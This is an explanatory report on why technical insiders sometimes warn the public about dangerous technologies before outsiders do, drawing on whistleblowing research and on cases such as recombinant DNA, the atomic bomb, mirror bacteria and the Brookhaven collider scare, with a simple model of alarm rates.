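# When Technical Insiders Raise Alarms Before Outsiders

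## Who counts as an insider and what counts as being first

People who build or study a dangerous technology are sometimes the first to warn the public about it. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Others with similar knowledge have kept quiet in public. Exxon's scientists were describing global warming to their managers by the early 1980s, but the public heard the warning from scientists elsewhere. The experts who now warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction include current and former employees of the companies that build it. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* compares their warnings with four earlier episodes in which scientists discussed whether their own field might cause a catastrophe.

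There are four competing explanations for why insiders speak first in some cases and stay silent in others. The technology may be so new that hardly anyone outside can judge it. Secrecy may keep outsiders from learning about it. Universities may respond differently than companies do when staff speak out. A senior scientist with a secure post may have less to lose than a junior one.

The European Commission's glossary entry *Whistleblower (Directive 2019/1937)* describes people inside organisations as "often the first to know" about threats to the public interest. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, the European Union's law on protecting whistleblowers, gives a reason in the case of unsafe products: the businesses that make and distribute them hold most of the evidence, so the people who work there are much closer to it. This might suggest that insiders should nearly always be the first to raise the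 alarm.

The first people to know about a harm are not always the first to speak about it, though. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Leaving aside the cases that the companies' own boards and managers revealed, employees were first in only 17%, though no other group was first more often. Fraud differs from dangerous technology, but it is a kind of hidden harm for which researchers have counted who spoke first across a large sample.

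### Inside the field and inside the organisation

"Insider" covers two overlapping groups. A field insider has first-hand technical knowledge from working in the field, regardless of employer. An organisation insider works for the body that builds or runs the technology. An engineer at a nuclear power company is both. The company's payroll clerk is an organisation insider but may be unable to read a reactor log. A university physicist who studies reactor accidents is only a field insider. An outsider is anyone who is neither, such as a regulator, a journalist, a campaigner or a scientist from another field.

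Lawyers and whistleblowing researchers usually define insiders broadly, by their connection to the organisation. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) uses the standard research definition, from Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, which covers disclosures by current and former members of an organisation. European Union law also protects contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, and even job applicants who learned something during recruitment. That breadth makes sense for a law about retaliation, since all of these people can suffer for speaking, but it is less useful for comparing explanations. Someone who resigns before speaking faces different consequences from someone who speaks while still employed, and some of the explanations are about those consequences. So a person who has left is no longer an organisation insider here, though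 usually still a field insider.

The totals can change a good deal depending on what counts as an insider's alarm. Auditors work for a separate firm, yet most of the auditors who exposed a fraud in the study by Dyck and colleagues used private information from inside the company. Counting these auditors, who account for about 10% of cases, with employees raises the insiders' share from 17% to about 27%. The frauds that companies disclosed themselves, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis, are a bigger problem because they make up about a third of the whole sample. If they count as alarms by insiders, insiders were first more than 40% of the time. None of these figures is wrong, but comparing cases requires using the same definition for all of them.

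### Noticing, warning inside and warning in public

"Raised the alarm" can refer to three separate events. Someone notices the danger, someone gives an internal warning to colleagues, managers or officials, and someone raises a public alarm that people outside the organisation and the field can read or hear. A different person can be first for each event, and years can pass between them.

European Union law separates "internal reporting" within an organisation, "external reporting" to the authorities, and "public disclosure". This report counts the first two as internal warnings, because the public learns no more from a letter in a regulator's file than from a memo to a manager.

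Most warnings never leave the organisation. Vandekerckhove and Phillips analysed the notes that advisers at a British whistleblowing charity had taken on 868 people who had raised a concern at work. On the first attempt, 89.6% went to someone inside the organisation, usually a line manager, and only 0.5% went to the media. People who tried again looked for a more independent listener, and the share who stayed inside fell to 72% on the second attempt and 60% on the third. But fewer people got that far (484 people tried twice, 142 three times and 22 four times), and those who did go outside mostly went to regulators and other official or professional bodies. The sample is limited because people whose managers fixed the problem at once had no reason to ring an advice line, the advisers' notes stop when the caller stops calling, and the callers came largely from health, social care and education.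 Still, the figures would have to be very distorted for going public to be common.

At the FBI's forensic laboratory, the gap was about six years. Grimes (2016) reports in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* that Frederic Whitehurst, who worked there, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 about unsound forensic tests. They ignored him, and the scandal became public in 1998. None of the delay came from a failure to notice the problem. Whitehurst was first at all three steps, so the order is simple.

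An employer need not be involved. In 2006 some members of the community that searches for extraterrestrial intelligence worried that colleagues who wanted to send messages into space might reach a hostile civilisation. One of them, the writer David Brin, considered taking the story to journalists. No manager was threatening him, but according to AI Impacts he wrote that he preferred to settle the matter among colleagues because publicity could hurt the whole field's reputation. The AI Impacts review concludes from its five cases that scientists by default keep talk of extinction risks within their own community.

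Even the public alarm can be hard to date. The press made Enron executive Sherron Watkins famous as the company's whistleblower. Dyck and colleagues instead credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, because they looked for whoever set the scandal in motion rather than whoever later added the most damaging details. They also concede that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the people they recorded as first, which would make their count of employees too low.

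A study must also decide how good a warning has to be before it counts. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* collects case histories of environmental and health hazards, and its opening question is when the first *credible scientific* early warning came. That standard is reasonable for a study of what governments ought to have known, but it biases a study of who speaks first towards field insiders, since a campaigner or a worried local doctor who spoke earlier may not meet it. A fairer rule is to take the earliest public alarm that named the danger, whoever gave it, and to judge its quality separately.

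### A simple model of who speaks first

Some arithmetic helps to keep order and delay apart. Take a group of people, either insiders or outsiders. Let *n* be the number of them who are able to judge the technology, *k* the chance in any one year that one of these people notices the danger, and *s* the chance that a person who has noticed it speaks publicly. The group's alarm rate, the average number of public alarms it would raise per year, is then

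h = n × k × s

Write h(in) for the insiders' rate and h(out) for the outsiders'. Suppose both rates stay constant and the alarms are independent of one another. In any very short stretch of time an insider alarm has a probability proportional to h(in), an outsider alarm has a probability proportional to h(out), and the chance of both at once is negligible. So if an alarm does come in that stretch, the probability that it comes from an insider is the insiders' share of the combined rate. The share is the same in every stretch, which makes it the probability that insiders are first overall:

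chance that insiders are first = h(in) / (h(in) + h(out))

The combined rate also fixes the delay:

expected wait for the first alarm = 1 / (h(in) + h(out))

These numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. There are 100 insiders able to judge the danger, each has a 5% chance per year of noticing it, and one in ten of those who notice will speak. Their alarm rate is 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 a year. There are 1,000 outsiders able to judge it, each has a 0.1% chance per year of noticing, and half of those who notice will speak. Their rate is also 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.5 a year, because their greater numbers and willingness to speak offset their lower chance of noticing. The two groups are therefore equally likely to be first, and the expected wait for the first alarm is one year.

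If the outsiders' rate drops from 0.5 to 0.1 and the insiders' rate stays at 0.5, the chance that insiders are first rises from 50% to 83%, and the expected wait grows from twelve months to twenty. If instead the insiders' rate rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and the outsiders' rate stays at 0.5, the chance that insiders are first is again 83%, but the expected wait shrinks to four months. The two cases look identical if we consider only who is first. But in the first case the public is worse off than before, because insiders are first more often only because outsiders fail to notice or speak.

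Each of the four explanations acts on particular terms:

- Novelty acts mainly on the outsiders' *n*. In a new field few people elsewhere have the training to judge the danger.
- Secrecy lowers the outsiders' *k*, because they cannot see the evidence, and the insiders' *s*, because they face penalties for revealing it. The two effects pull in opposite directions on the order and in the same direction on the delay. Secrecy can also lower the insiders' own *k*, if managers split the work up so that few people see the whole.
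- Employment at a university or a company acts mostly on *s*, though a company can also raise its scientists' *k* by giving them data that nobody else has.
- Career stage and job security act on *s* as well, but they vary from one person to the next within the same organisation.

The fraud data give some reason to treat *k* and *s* separately. Dyck and colleagues estimate that access to inside information raised the chance that a given type of person would expose a fraud by 15 percentage points, which is an effect on noticing. The effect disappeared when they gave more weight to the biggest frauds, perhaps because a large enough reward makes outsiders willing to investigate. Money seems to have affected whether people spoke. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and such claims are common in health care. Employees were the first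 to expose 41% of health-care frauds, compared with 14% of frauds in all other industries. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for features of the industries, and it is hard to see why health-care employees would be three times as good at noticing fraud.

Grimes published a similar model to estimate how long a large conspiracy could stay secret. He gave each of *N* people who know the secret a constant yearly probability *p* of leaking it, on purpose or by accident. The yearly leak rate in his formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is close to N × p as long as that product is small, so his *p* corresponds to *k* × *s* in this model. His estimates of *p* range from about 4 in a million, for the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, to about 2.5 in 10,000, for the FBI laboratory. In the worked example above, *k* × *s* is 0.005, about 20 times his highest estimate.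 At that estimate, 100 insiders would have an alarm rate of about 0.025 a year. The public would wait around 40 years for an alarm if it relied on them alone, and if outsiders had an alarm rate of 0.5 a year, the insiders would be first less than 5% of the time.

That is probably too pessimistic. Grimes deliberately overcounted the people who knew each secret, which lowers *p*. For PRISM, he counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency, about 30,000 people. Even so, his result is a reason not to treat the convenient numbers in the example as realistic. His model also doesn't include outsiders, so it can estimate how long a secret lasts but not who exposes it.

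Both models assume that the past does not affect the present. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which uses a later version of the leak model, describes the process as "memoryless": each leak is an independent event, as likely this year as last. Real alarms break this assumption in several ways. An accident raises *k* for everybody at once. Colleagues read the same memo and notice together. The first person to warn takes extra blame (the first-warner problem), so *s* may be low until somebody speaks and much higher afterwards. People like Whitehurst spend years on internal warnings between noticing and speaking out, and the formula has no term for that lag. The model helps keep track of what each explanation accounts for, but it cannot forecast a date.

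### Silent cases and false alarms

Testing the four explanations requires comparing famous warnings by insiders with silent cases, in which insiders knew of a danger but raised no public alarm before outsiders did. Suppose, using invented numbers, that eight of ten warnings and 32 of 40 silent cases concern brand-new technologies. The share is 80% in both groups, so novelty does not explain why some insiders spoke and others did not. Someone who studied only the ten warnings could not discover this, and might conclude that novelty makes insiders speak.

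Dyck and colleagues run into the same problem when they ask how much whistleblowing harms the whistleblower. Their data include only people who decided to speak, presumably because they thought it worthwhile. Employees who kept quiet may well have expected worse consequences, so the data understate what the average employee would face. Even in this sample, 82% of the employees who gave their names alleged that they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

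The sample excludes frauds that nobody caught and frauds that someone inside stopped early. Similarly, an engineer whose memo leads to a quiet repair raises no public alarm, so historians who count only public alarms will miss one of the better outcomes. Lists of silent cases also omit dangers that insiders knew about but nobody has ever revealed, so these lists are too short and overrepresent secrets that came out. Grimes estimated *p* from three such secrets. He grants that the estimate may be too high for that reason, but argues that his cautious choices elsewhere more than make up for it. That may be true of secrets in general, but three exposed cases cannot establish it.

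The count must also include false alarms, meaning warnings about a danger that later evidence shows to be absent or much smaller than feared. A group that speaks up at the slightest suspicion will often be first, but it will also often be wrong. Field insiders raise false alarms too. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, similar to the one behind the pandemic of 1918–1919, and one of them died. Federal health officials and their scientific advisers urged mass vaccination, and President Ford set out to immunise the whole country. About 40 million people had the vaccine, some died as a result of the programme, and the epidemic never came. A false alarm can still be sensible. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the fear had a basis, since no new strain of flu had until then appeared without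 causing a major epidemic.

Outsiders are sometimes first too. In 1999, media reports suggested that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, might create miniature black holes that would destroy the Earth. The physicists had not published a risk assessment. They wrote one after the press coverage and found that a catastrophe was very unlikely.

People disagree about how common false alarms are. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case histories, published in 2001, contained only cases in which someone gave a warning and nobody acted in time. The editors asked industry for examples of action taken on false alarms but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner then found 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as overreactions, and accepted four of them as false alarms: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn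 disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

The count of four out of 88 is best read as a minimum. Hansen and Tickner were studying mistaken regulation, so they set aside any alarm that led to no government action. This excluded the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which is a false alarm by the definition used here. Large studies found no link, and the claim was harmful because some parents stopped vaccinating their children. Cox (2007) also argued, in *Regulatory False Positives*, that the criteria used in the research behind the count label many highly uncertain risks as "real".

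The comparison should also include insiders who worried privately about a danger that turned out not to be real. During the Second World War, some of the physicists building the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They told one another, the question reached officials in Washington, and their calculations indicated that it would not happen. AI Impacts notes that the public knew nothing of it until many years later. A list of warnings leaves these physicists out because they raised no public alarm. But their case is not evidence that secrecy suppresses true warnings, because the fear it kept from the public was unfounded.

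## New technologies that few outsiders understand

When a technique is new, almost everyone who could recognise its dangers is working on it, so if anyone raises an alarm, it will probably be an insider. Regulators have not hired specialists in it, journalists have not heard of it, and scientists in neighbouring fields may not know about unpublished results. The insiders' advantage shrinks as papers, conference talks and newspaper articles spread the knowledge.

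How much this head start matters depends on its length. Keep the insiders' alarm rate at 0.5 a year, as in the earlier example, and suppose that outsiders can raise no alarm for the first *L* years and have a rate of 0.5 a year after that. The chance that insiders stay silent for the whole head start is e^(−0.5L), and from then on the two groups are equally likely to speak first. So

chance that insiders are first = 1 − ½ × e^(−0.5L)

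Insiders have a 96% chance of raising the first alarm with a five-year head start, compared with 52% with a one-month head start. A lead of a few weeks therefore makes very little difference unless insiders speak up quickly. The five-year lead also lengthens the expected wait for the first alarm from 12 months to 23, because outsiders can't raise one during that time.

### The nuclear chain reaction

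The history of the atomic bomb shows unusually clearly how long insiders can understand a technology before outsiders do. In a nuclear chain reaction, each atomic reaction sets off more than one further reaction, so the release of energy grows exponentially. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of this in Britain in 1933 and kept it secret because he saw its military uses. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea independently in 1934 but did little with it. Ord identifies nobody else who had the idea until 1939.

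Physicists had access to the evidence but were slow to understand it, so in the model's terms the insiders' *k* was low too. Enrico Fermi's team split uranium atoms in 1934 but believed they had made new, heavier elements. Ida Noddack proposed the right explanation that year, but she had no proof and little influence. The German chemist Otto Hahn did not discover fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, until December 1938.

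Szilard had been ahead of nearly all his colleagues for more than five years, but they caught up within about a week once the news of fission became public in January 1939. Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France and Robert Oppenheimer in the United States each saw the possibility of a chain reaction. Joliot-Curie's team published articles in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April, and the later one showed that fission released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. The *New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of large fission explosions on 29 April, about three months after the news of fission.

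Szilard used his lead to give internal warnings, not public ones. Nobody had ordered him to keep quiet, since the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, did not yet exist. He took out a secret patent in 1934. In 1939 he pressed Fermi and Joliot-Curie to withhold their results, and that August he and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt. MIRI's *New report*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of Katja Grace's study of Szilard, credits him with keeping many sensitive results out of print until Joliot-Curie refused to cooperate. In Grace's account, Joliot-Curie's publication led several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. She thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but perhaps had little practical effect because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

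Novelty explains why Szilard knew before almost anyone else, and it may also have given him a reason to stay silent. When hardly anyone knows that a weapon is possible, anyone who warns the public also tells rivals that it is worth trying to build. So for some technologies, the insiders' *s* may be lowest in the years when their lead is longest.

### Recombinant DNA

The biologists who developed recombinant DNA in the early 1970s had no wartime enemy to hide their work from, and they eventually warned the public. By then people outside the laboratories were already uneasy about genetics in general. In November 1969 Jim Shapiro and Jonathan Beckwith, who had just isolated a single gene at Harvard, warned that the public needed to know how genetic manipulation might harm society. The *New York Times* followed with an article headed "Playing with Biological Fire". *Shifting Values and Shifting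 Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, shows that the press was widely using the term "genetic engineering" by the early 1970s. But much of this worry was about eugenics and who would control the new methods, and only people who knew that a particular experiment was planned could worry about it.

Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reconstructs, partly from an interview Janet Mertz gave in 1977, what happened when she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria. Mertz was a graduate student who had joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University in December 1970. She intended to link DNA from the virus, SV40, to a plasmid, a piece of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the combination into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The bacteria would then copy the virus's genes for her to study.

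In June 1971 Mertz went to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, in New York State, for a three-week course on animal viruses and cell culture. Robert Pollack, a young researcher there, ran the course and led a discussion of safety. When Mertz described her plan, Pollack objected that it might create gut bacteria that carried cancer-causing genes and could spread among people. He insisted that the experiment stop, and he telephoned Berg. An article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society quotes him as fearing "a real disaster" if one of the agents then in laboratories turned out to cause cancer in humans.

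Berg, who ran his own laboratory, at first saw no real danger. Mertz, who had not seriously considered the risk before, gave up the project. She was concerned about infection, but she also already had doubts about developing genetic engineering at all. Work on the molecules themselves continued, and in October 1971 David Jackson, a postdoctoral researcher in Berg's group, joined SV40 to a plasmid in a test tube with help from the student Peter Lobban. That winter Berg consulted the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg and suspended this line of work. In early 1972 he assured Pollack that his laboratory would not put SV40 genes into *E. coli*.

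The technique soon became much easier. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis, a new assistant professor at Stanford, found that a single enzyme would cut DNA from different sources so that the ends stuck together. When Mertz reported this at a meeting in Cold Spring Harbor that August, someone asked whether she had put the new molecules into bacteria. She answered that she had sterilised them instead. By then the warning was more than a year old and still circulating among specialists.

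In January 1973 Berg and others held a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Berg told the participants that if they did not at least define the hazards, they would be choosing "to play Russian roulette" with other people's health as well as their own. Francis Black of Yale worried about the harm that precautions might do. He said that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research would save. Berg then had his own staff tested. All of them had antibodies to the tumour virus SV40, which meant that they had been exposed to it, but none had fallen ill.

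The matter spread beyond this circle because of another experiment, by Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco. They had joined plasmids carrying genes for antibiotic resistance and got *E. coli* to copy the combined DNA. Cohen wanted to wait until they published, but Boyer announced the work in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, a specialist research meeting. Younger scientists there raised broad questions about the technique. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine that some hybrid molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public". The letter appeared in print before the end of the year. *A Controversy On Tape*, a study of oral histories of the debate, dates the decision to go public to this conference.

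Few people outside science would have read that letter, and the newspapers did not inform everyone else. The Academy asked Berg to lead a panel, which met in April 1974. David Baltimore, a panel member, told a *New York Times* reporter about a newer experiment in which John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had cloned frog genes in bacteria with Cohen and Boyer. According to Yi, the resulting article described bacteria that might one day make insulin and did not specifically mention biological hazards. The reporter depended on insiders to learn of the work, so his readers heard about the benefits before they heard about the hazards. The panel published its call for a moratorium a few weeks after the article, on 26 July 1974.

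In a letter published in *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's journal, the panel asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria types of antibiotic resistance they did not already have, or link genes from animal viruses to plasmids. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all of them complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, and concluded that the research should resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976.

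Insiders were thus first at every step, and everyone who helped spread the warning or act on it worked in the field. Even so, three years passed between Pollack's telephone call and the moratorium. Pollack, who first objected to Berg's experiment, was an insider to the field but not to Berg's organisation, Stanford.

Because so few others understood the work, the scientists could also decide which dangers the alarm would cover. The planners of the 1975 meeting considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had taught Mertz. He proposed to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research, and he was not invited. Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. It was also not widely known, even in the field, that Stanford had applied in November 1974 to patent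 the technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the call for a moratorium. Berg knew, and he worried that publicity about the patent might derail the discussion of safety.

Within a few years, researchers' experience with engineered genes indicated that the danger was minimal. AI Impacts quotes Berg as saying in 2007 that the scientists "overestimated the risks" but had no data and were right to be prudent. In 2015 he went further, saying the committee members had believed at the time that there was probably little or no risk, though nobody could say it was zero. The 1974 letter was therefore a false alarm by the definition used here, but a mild one, since it called for a delay while somebody assessed the hazard. With new technologies in general, insiders are the only people who can warn, and they have no record of accidents to help them decide whether to do so.

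### Mirror bacteria

A more recent warning, about mirror bacteria, came much earlier in a technology's development, and nobody can make these bacteria yet. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Known organisms build their DNA from right-handed components and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

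In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria (*Confronting risks of mirror life*). Immune systems rely heavily on the shape of molecules, so they might fail to recognise mirror bacteria or clear them from the body. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many other predators might be unable to eat them. The bacteria could then spread as an invasive species, causing lethal infections in many plants and animals, including humans. Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody permit or fund research aimed at making mirror bacteria, but they would still allow research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs and cannot reproduce.

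The 38 signatories included experts in immunology, ecology, plant disease and biosecurity as well as synthetic biology. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Some had wanted to build mirror organisms themselves. Katarzyna Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working on a mirror cell and, Common Dreams reported, changed direction the year before the warning. George Church, another signatory, had promoted mirror life in *Regenesis*, his book with Ed Regis. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, mirror organisms were attractive because they would not interact with the rest of life or catch its infections. The signatories now worry that this isolation, which was supposed to keep the organisms contained, might leave nothing to stop them from spreading.

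Most of the group doubted at first that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. They changed their minds during the analysis for a technical report, which was 299 pages long according to Zimmer (2024) in the *New York Times*. Scientists had warned against making such organisms as early as 1992, according to Ireland (2026) in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. According to the *Science* article, others had considered the danger but nobody had analysed it thoroughly. Under the rule of counting the earliest public alarm, this alarm is more than thirty years old, and the 2024 work provided a much better argument for it. Throughout that time, few outsiders understood the subject and most specialists weren't worried.

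This delay may have done little harm, since the signatories estimated that the first mirror bacterium was 10 to 30 years away. The response has been quicker. In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers met, again at Asilomar, and signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations that September, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, a paper on detecting such organisms. The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life is growing. Ireland reports that the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, but that no group is now known to be pursuing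 one.

Outsiders have begun to check the argument, but two years after the 2024 warning, some of the apparent agreement between insiders and outsiders still comes from the same people. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (June 2026), the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall, who had not signed the warning, applied a test they had designed for experiments on dangerous viruses and found that the risks far outweigh the benefits. They also gave some reasons to think the danger might be smaller. The immune system can make antibodies against certain bacterial coatings that contain mirror-type amino acids. And since most microbes will not grow in a laboratory, mirror life might already exist undetected, in which case the natural world may be able to cope with it, though they stress that there is no evidence for this. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues,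 November 2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation, explains the subject to governments. One of its five writers, Matthew Nicotra, had signed the warning. *Mirror life at the crossroads* notes that signatories also set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which has organised international meetings on the subject.

### Doubt among those closest to the work

The novelty of a technology helps explain who can notice a danger, but it explains less about which insiders will have doubts. MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that uncertainty is lowest among people who are committed to a technology but only use it. This low point is the trough. The people who produce the knowledge about the technology are fairly uncertain, because they know how much judgement went into each result. Uncertainty is also higher among people who are further removed from the technology or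 hostile to it, so confidence does not rise steadily with knowledge. For example, an engineer who has tested a missile guidance system knows the assumptions behind its accuracy figure, while an officer who uses the figure for planning may not.

If MacKenzie is right, insiders would still be better placed to notice dangers after a technology stops being new, and managers and enthusiastic customers would be poor judges of warnings from the people who do the work. But he offers the curve as a schematic summary of several pieces of research, and it concerns doubt, which people can easily keep to themselves.

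The recombinant DNA case shows how hard the idea is to test. If the technology is the joining of DNA, Berg's laboratory was closest to it, yet Berg was confident and Pollack, a step away, had doubts, which is the opposite of what the idea predicts. If the technology is work with tumour viruses, the case fits well. Berg had sent Mertz to Pollack's course because she had little experience of growing animal cells, and according to the National Library of Medicine's history, biochemists tended to treat viruses as chemical reagents and lacked the safety habits of microbiologists. On that reading, Pollack was the producer and Berg's group were the committed users. Because the fit depends on which technology someone chooses to measure distance from, the curve cannot predict much.

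Mirror bacteria raise the same problem, since the researchers who hoped to build them were not the early doubters. In both cases, the missing knowledge was about what a product of the technique might do in a living body. The first doubts about a new field may be more likely to come from specialists in neighboring fields, who know the hazardous ingredient well and have no project that depends on it.

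### The collider scare at Brookhaven

Outsiders can raise the alarm before insiders even when few people understand a technology, as they did with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The machine was built to smash gold nuclei together at enormous energies, and very few people could say what might come out. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) relates that in 1999 a correspondent named Wagner wrote to the editor of a science magazine to ask about black holes at Brookhaven. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that the collider could not credibly produce them. He then brought up another possibility, strangelets, and called a disaster involving them "not plausible". According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), his reply brought a surge of media inquiries.

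A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. Most strangelets would be harmless or would decay at once, but a stable one with a negative charge might fuse with ordinary nuclei, grow, and eventually consume the Earth. Outsiders could ask about black holes because they were widely known, but it took a specialist, who was trying to reassure people, to bring up strangelets.

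Brookhaven's director appointed four physicists to review the dangers: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Wilczek, all of MIT, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. They finished by the end of September 1999. In their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they concluded that catastrophe was "firmly excluded" on the basis of established physics. They also calculated upper limits on the chance of disaster from the Moon's survival. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, producing collisions like those in the machine. Dar and colleagues based another limit on how often stars explode, since strangelets ought to destroy stars too. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, they declared the experiments safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

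Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, thought the observational limits far too weak to reassure anyone. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied them by the number of people alive. Dar and colleagues' main limit was a chance of 2 in 100 million over the ten years that the collider would run. With a world population of six billion, this gives

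0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

The committee's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent stresses that these limits are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. They show only that the observations alone cannot rule out a risk that society would refuse to accept from, say, a radiation leak. He argues, by comparison with radiation policy, that the chance of global catastrophe should be no higher than about one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year, even if future generations are given no value.

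Kent also found plain mistakes. Dar and colleagues had written that their limit made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. The limit allowed a 2 in 100 million chance of destruction in each ten-year run. Over 50 million runs those chances add up to one, so the limit is compatible with near-certain destruction at some point in that period. The first version of the committee's report had described limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the committee removed the phrase and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. As Kent understood it, the US government had by then authorised the experiments partly because of the original wording.

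None of this means that the collider was dangerous. The committee considered its theoretical arguments sufficient without the observations, and Kent accepts that physicists generally find the arguments against dangerous strangelets convincing. The scare counts as a false alarm, this time raised by outsiders, though it prompted the safety review. Years before the scare, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had examined whether a collider might destabilise empty space, and had concluded from natural collisions that this was very unlikely.

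The case calls for a change to the model, in which *n* stood for the people able to judge a technology. A person can raise an alarm without that ability. Wagner needed only a frightening idea and somewhere to publish it. Scarce expertise matters more after the alarm is raised, because the only people who can answer it may be those who want the experiment to go ahead. Kent wanted scientists to agree on acceptable risks well in advance and to include experts with no stake in the experiment. A very new field may have hardly any such experts. Still, the errors Kent found in the reassurances were about risk, and he could expose them without settling whether strangelets exist.

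## Knowledge kept inside by secrecy

Kent could check the collider physicists' arithmetic because they had published it. When a government or a company keeps its work secret, an outsider with the right training has nothing to check. Secrecy can therefore let insiders notice a danger first, even in a field that many outsiders understand. It also makes them less likely to warn anyone, because those who reveal the secret may lose their jobs or go to prison.

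The earlier worked example shows how these effects combine. Without secrecy, insiders and outsiders each had an alarm rate of 0.5 a year. Suppose that secrecy cuts the outsiders' *k*, their yearly chance of noticing, from 0.001 to 0.0001, and cuts the insiders' *s*, the chance that someone who has noticed will speak publicly, from 0.1 to 0.02. Then

h(in) = 100 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1

h(out) = 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.05

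chance that insiders are first = 0.1 / 0.15 = 2/3

expected wait for the first alarm = 1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7 years

Insiders are now twice as likely as outsiders to be first, although each of them is five times less likely to speak. The public waits almost seven times as long. Applying the two cuts separately shows where the delay comes from:

| | Chance that insiders are first | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
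| No secrecy | 50% | 1 year |
| Outsiders cannot see the evidence | 91% | 1.8 years |
| Insiders face penalties for speaking | 17% | 1.7 years |
| Both | 67% | 6.7 years |

Either cut alone delays warning the public by less than a year, because the other group can still raise the alarm, but both cuts together delay it by more than five years.

In this model, secrecy always lengthens the expected wait for a warning, but it can make insiders either more or less likely to warn first. The odds that insiders are first are h(in) / h(out). Here secrecy cuts the insiders' *s* to a fifth of its original value and the outsiders' *k* to a tenth, so the odds double. If the penalties were harsh enough to cut *s* to 0.01, the two cuts would cancel and the odds would be even again. At an *s* of 0.002, insiders would be first only one time in six, and the expected wait would be nearly 17 years. To predict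 who is likely to warn first about a secret project, we therefore need to know whether the secrecy does more to keep outsiders from knowing or to keep insiders from speaking.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

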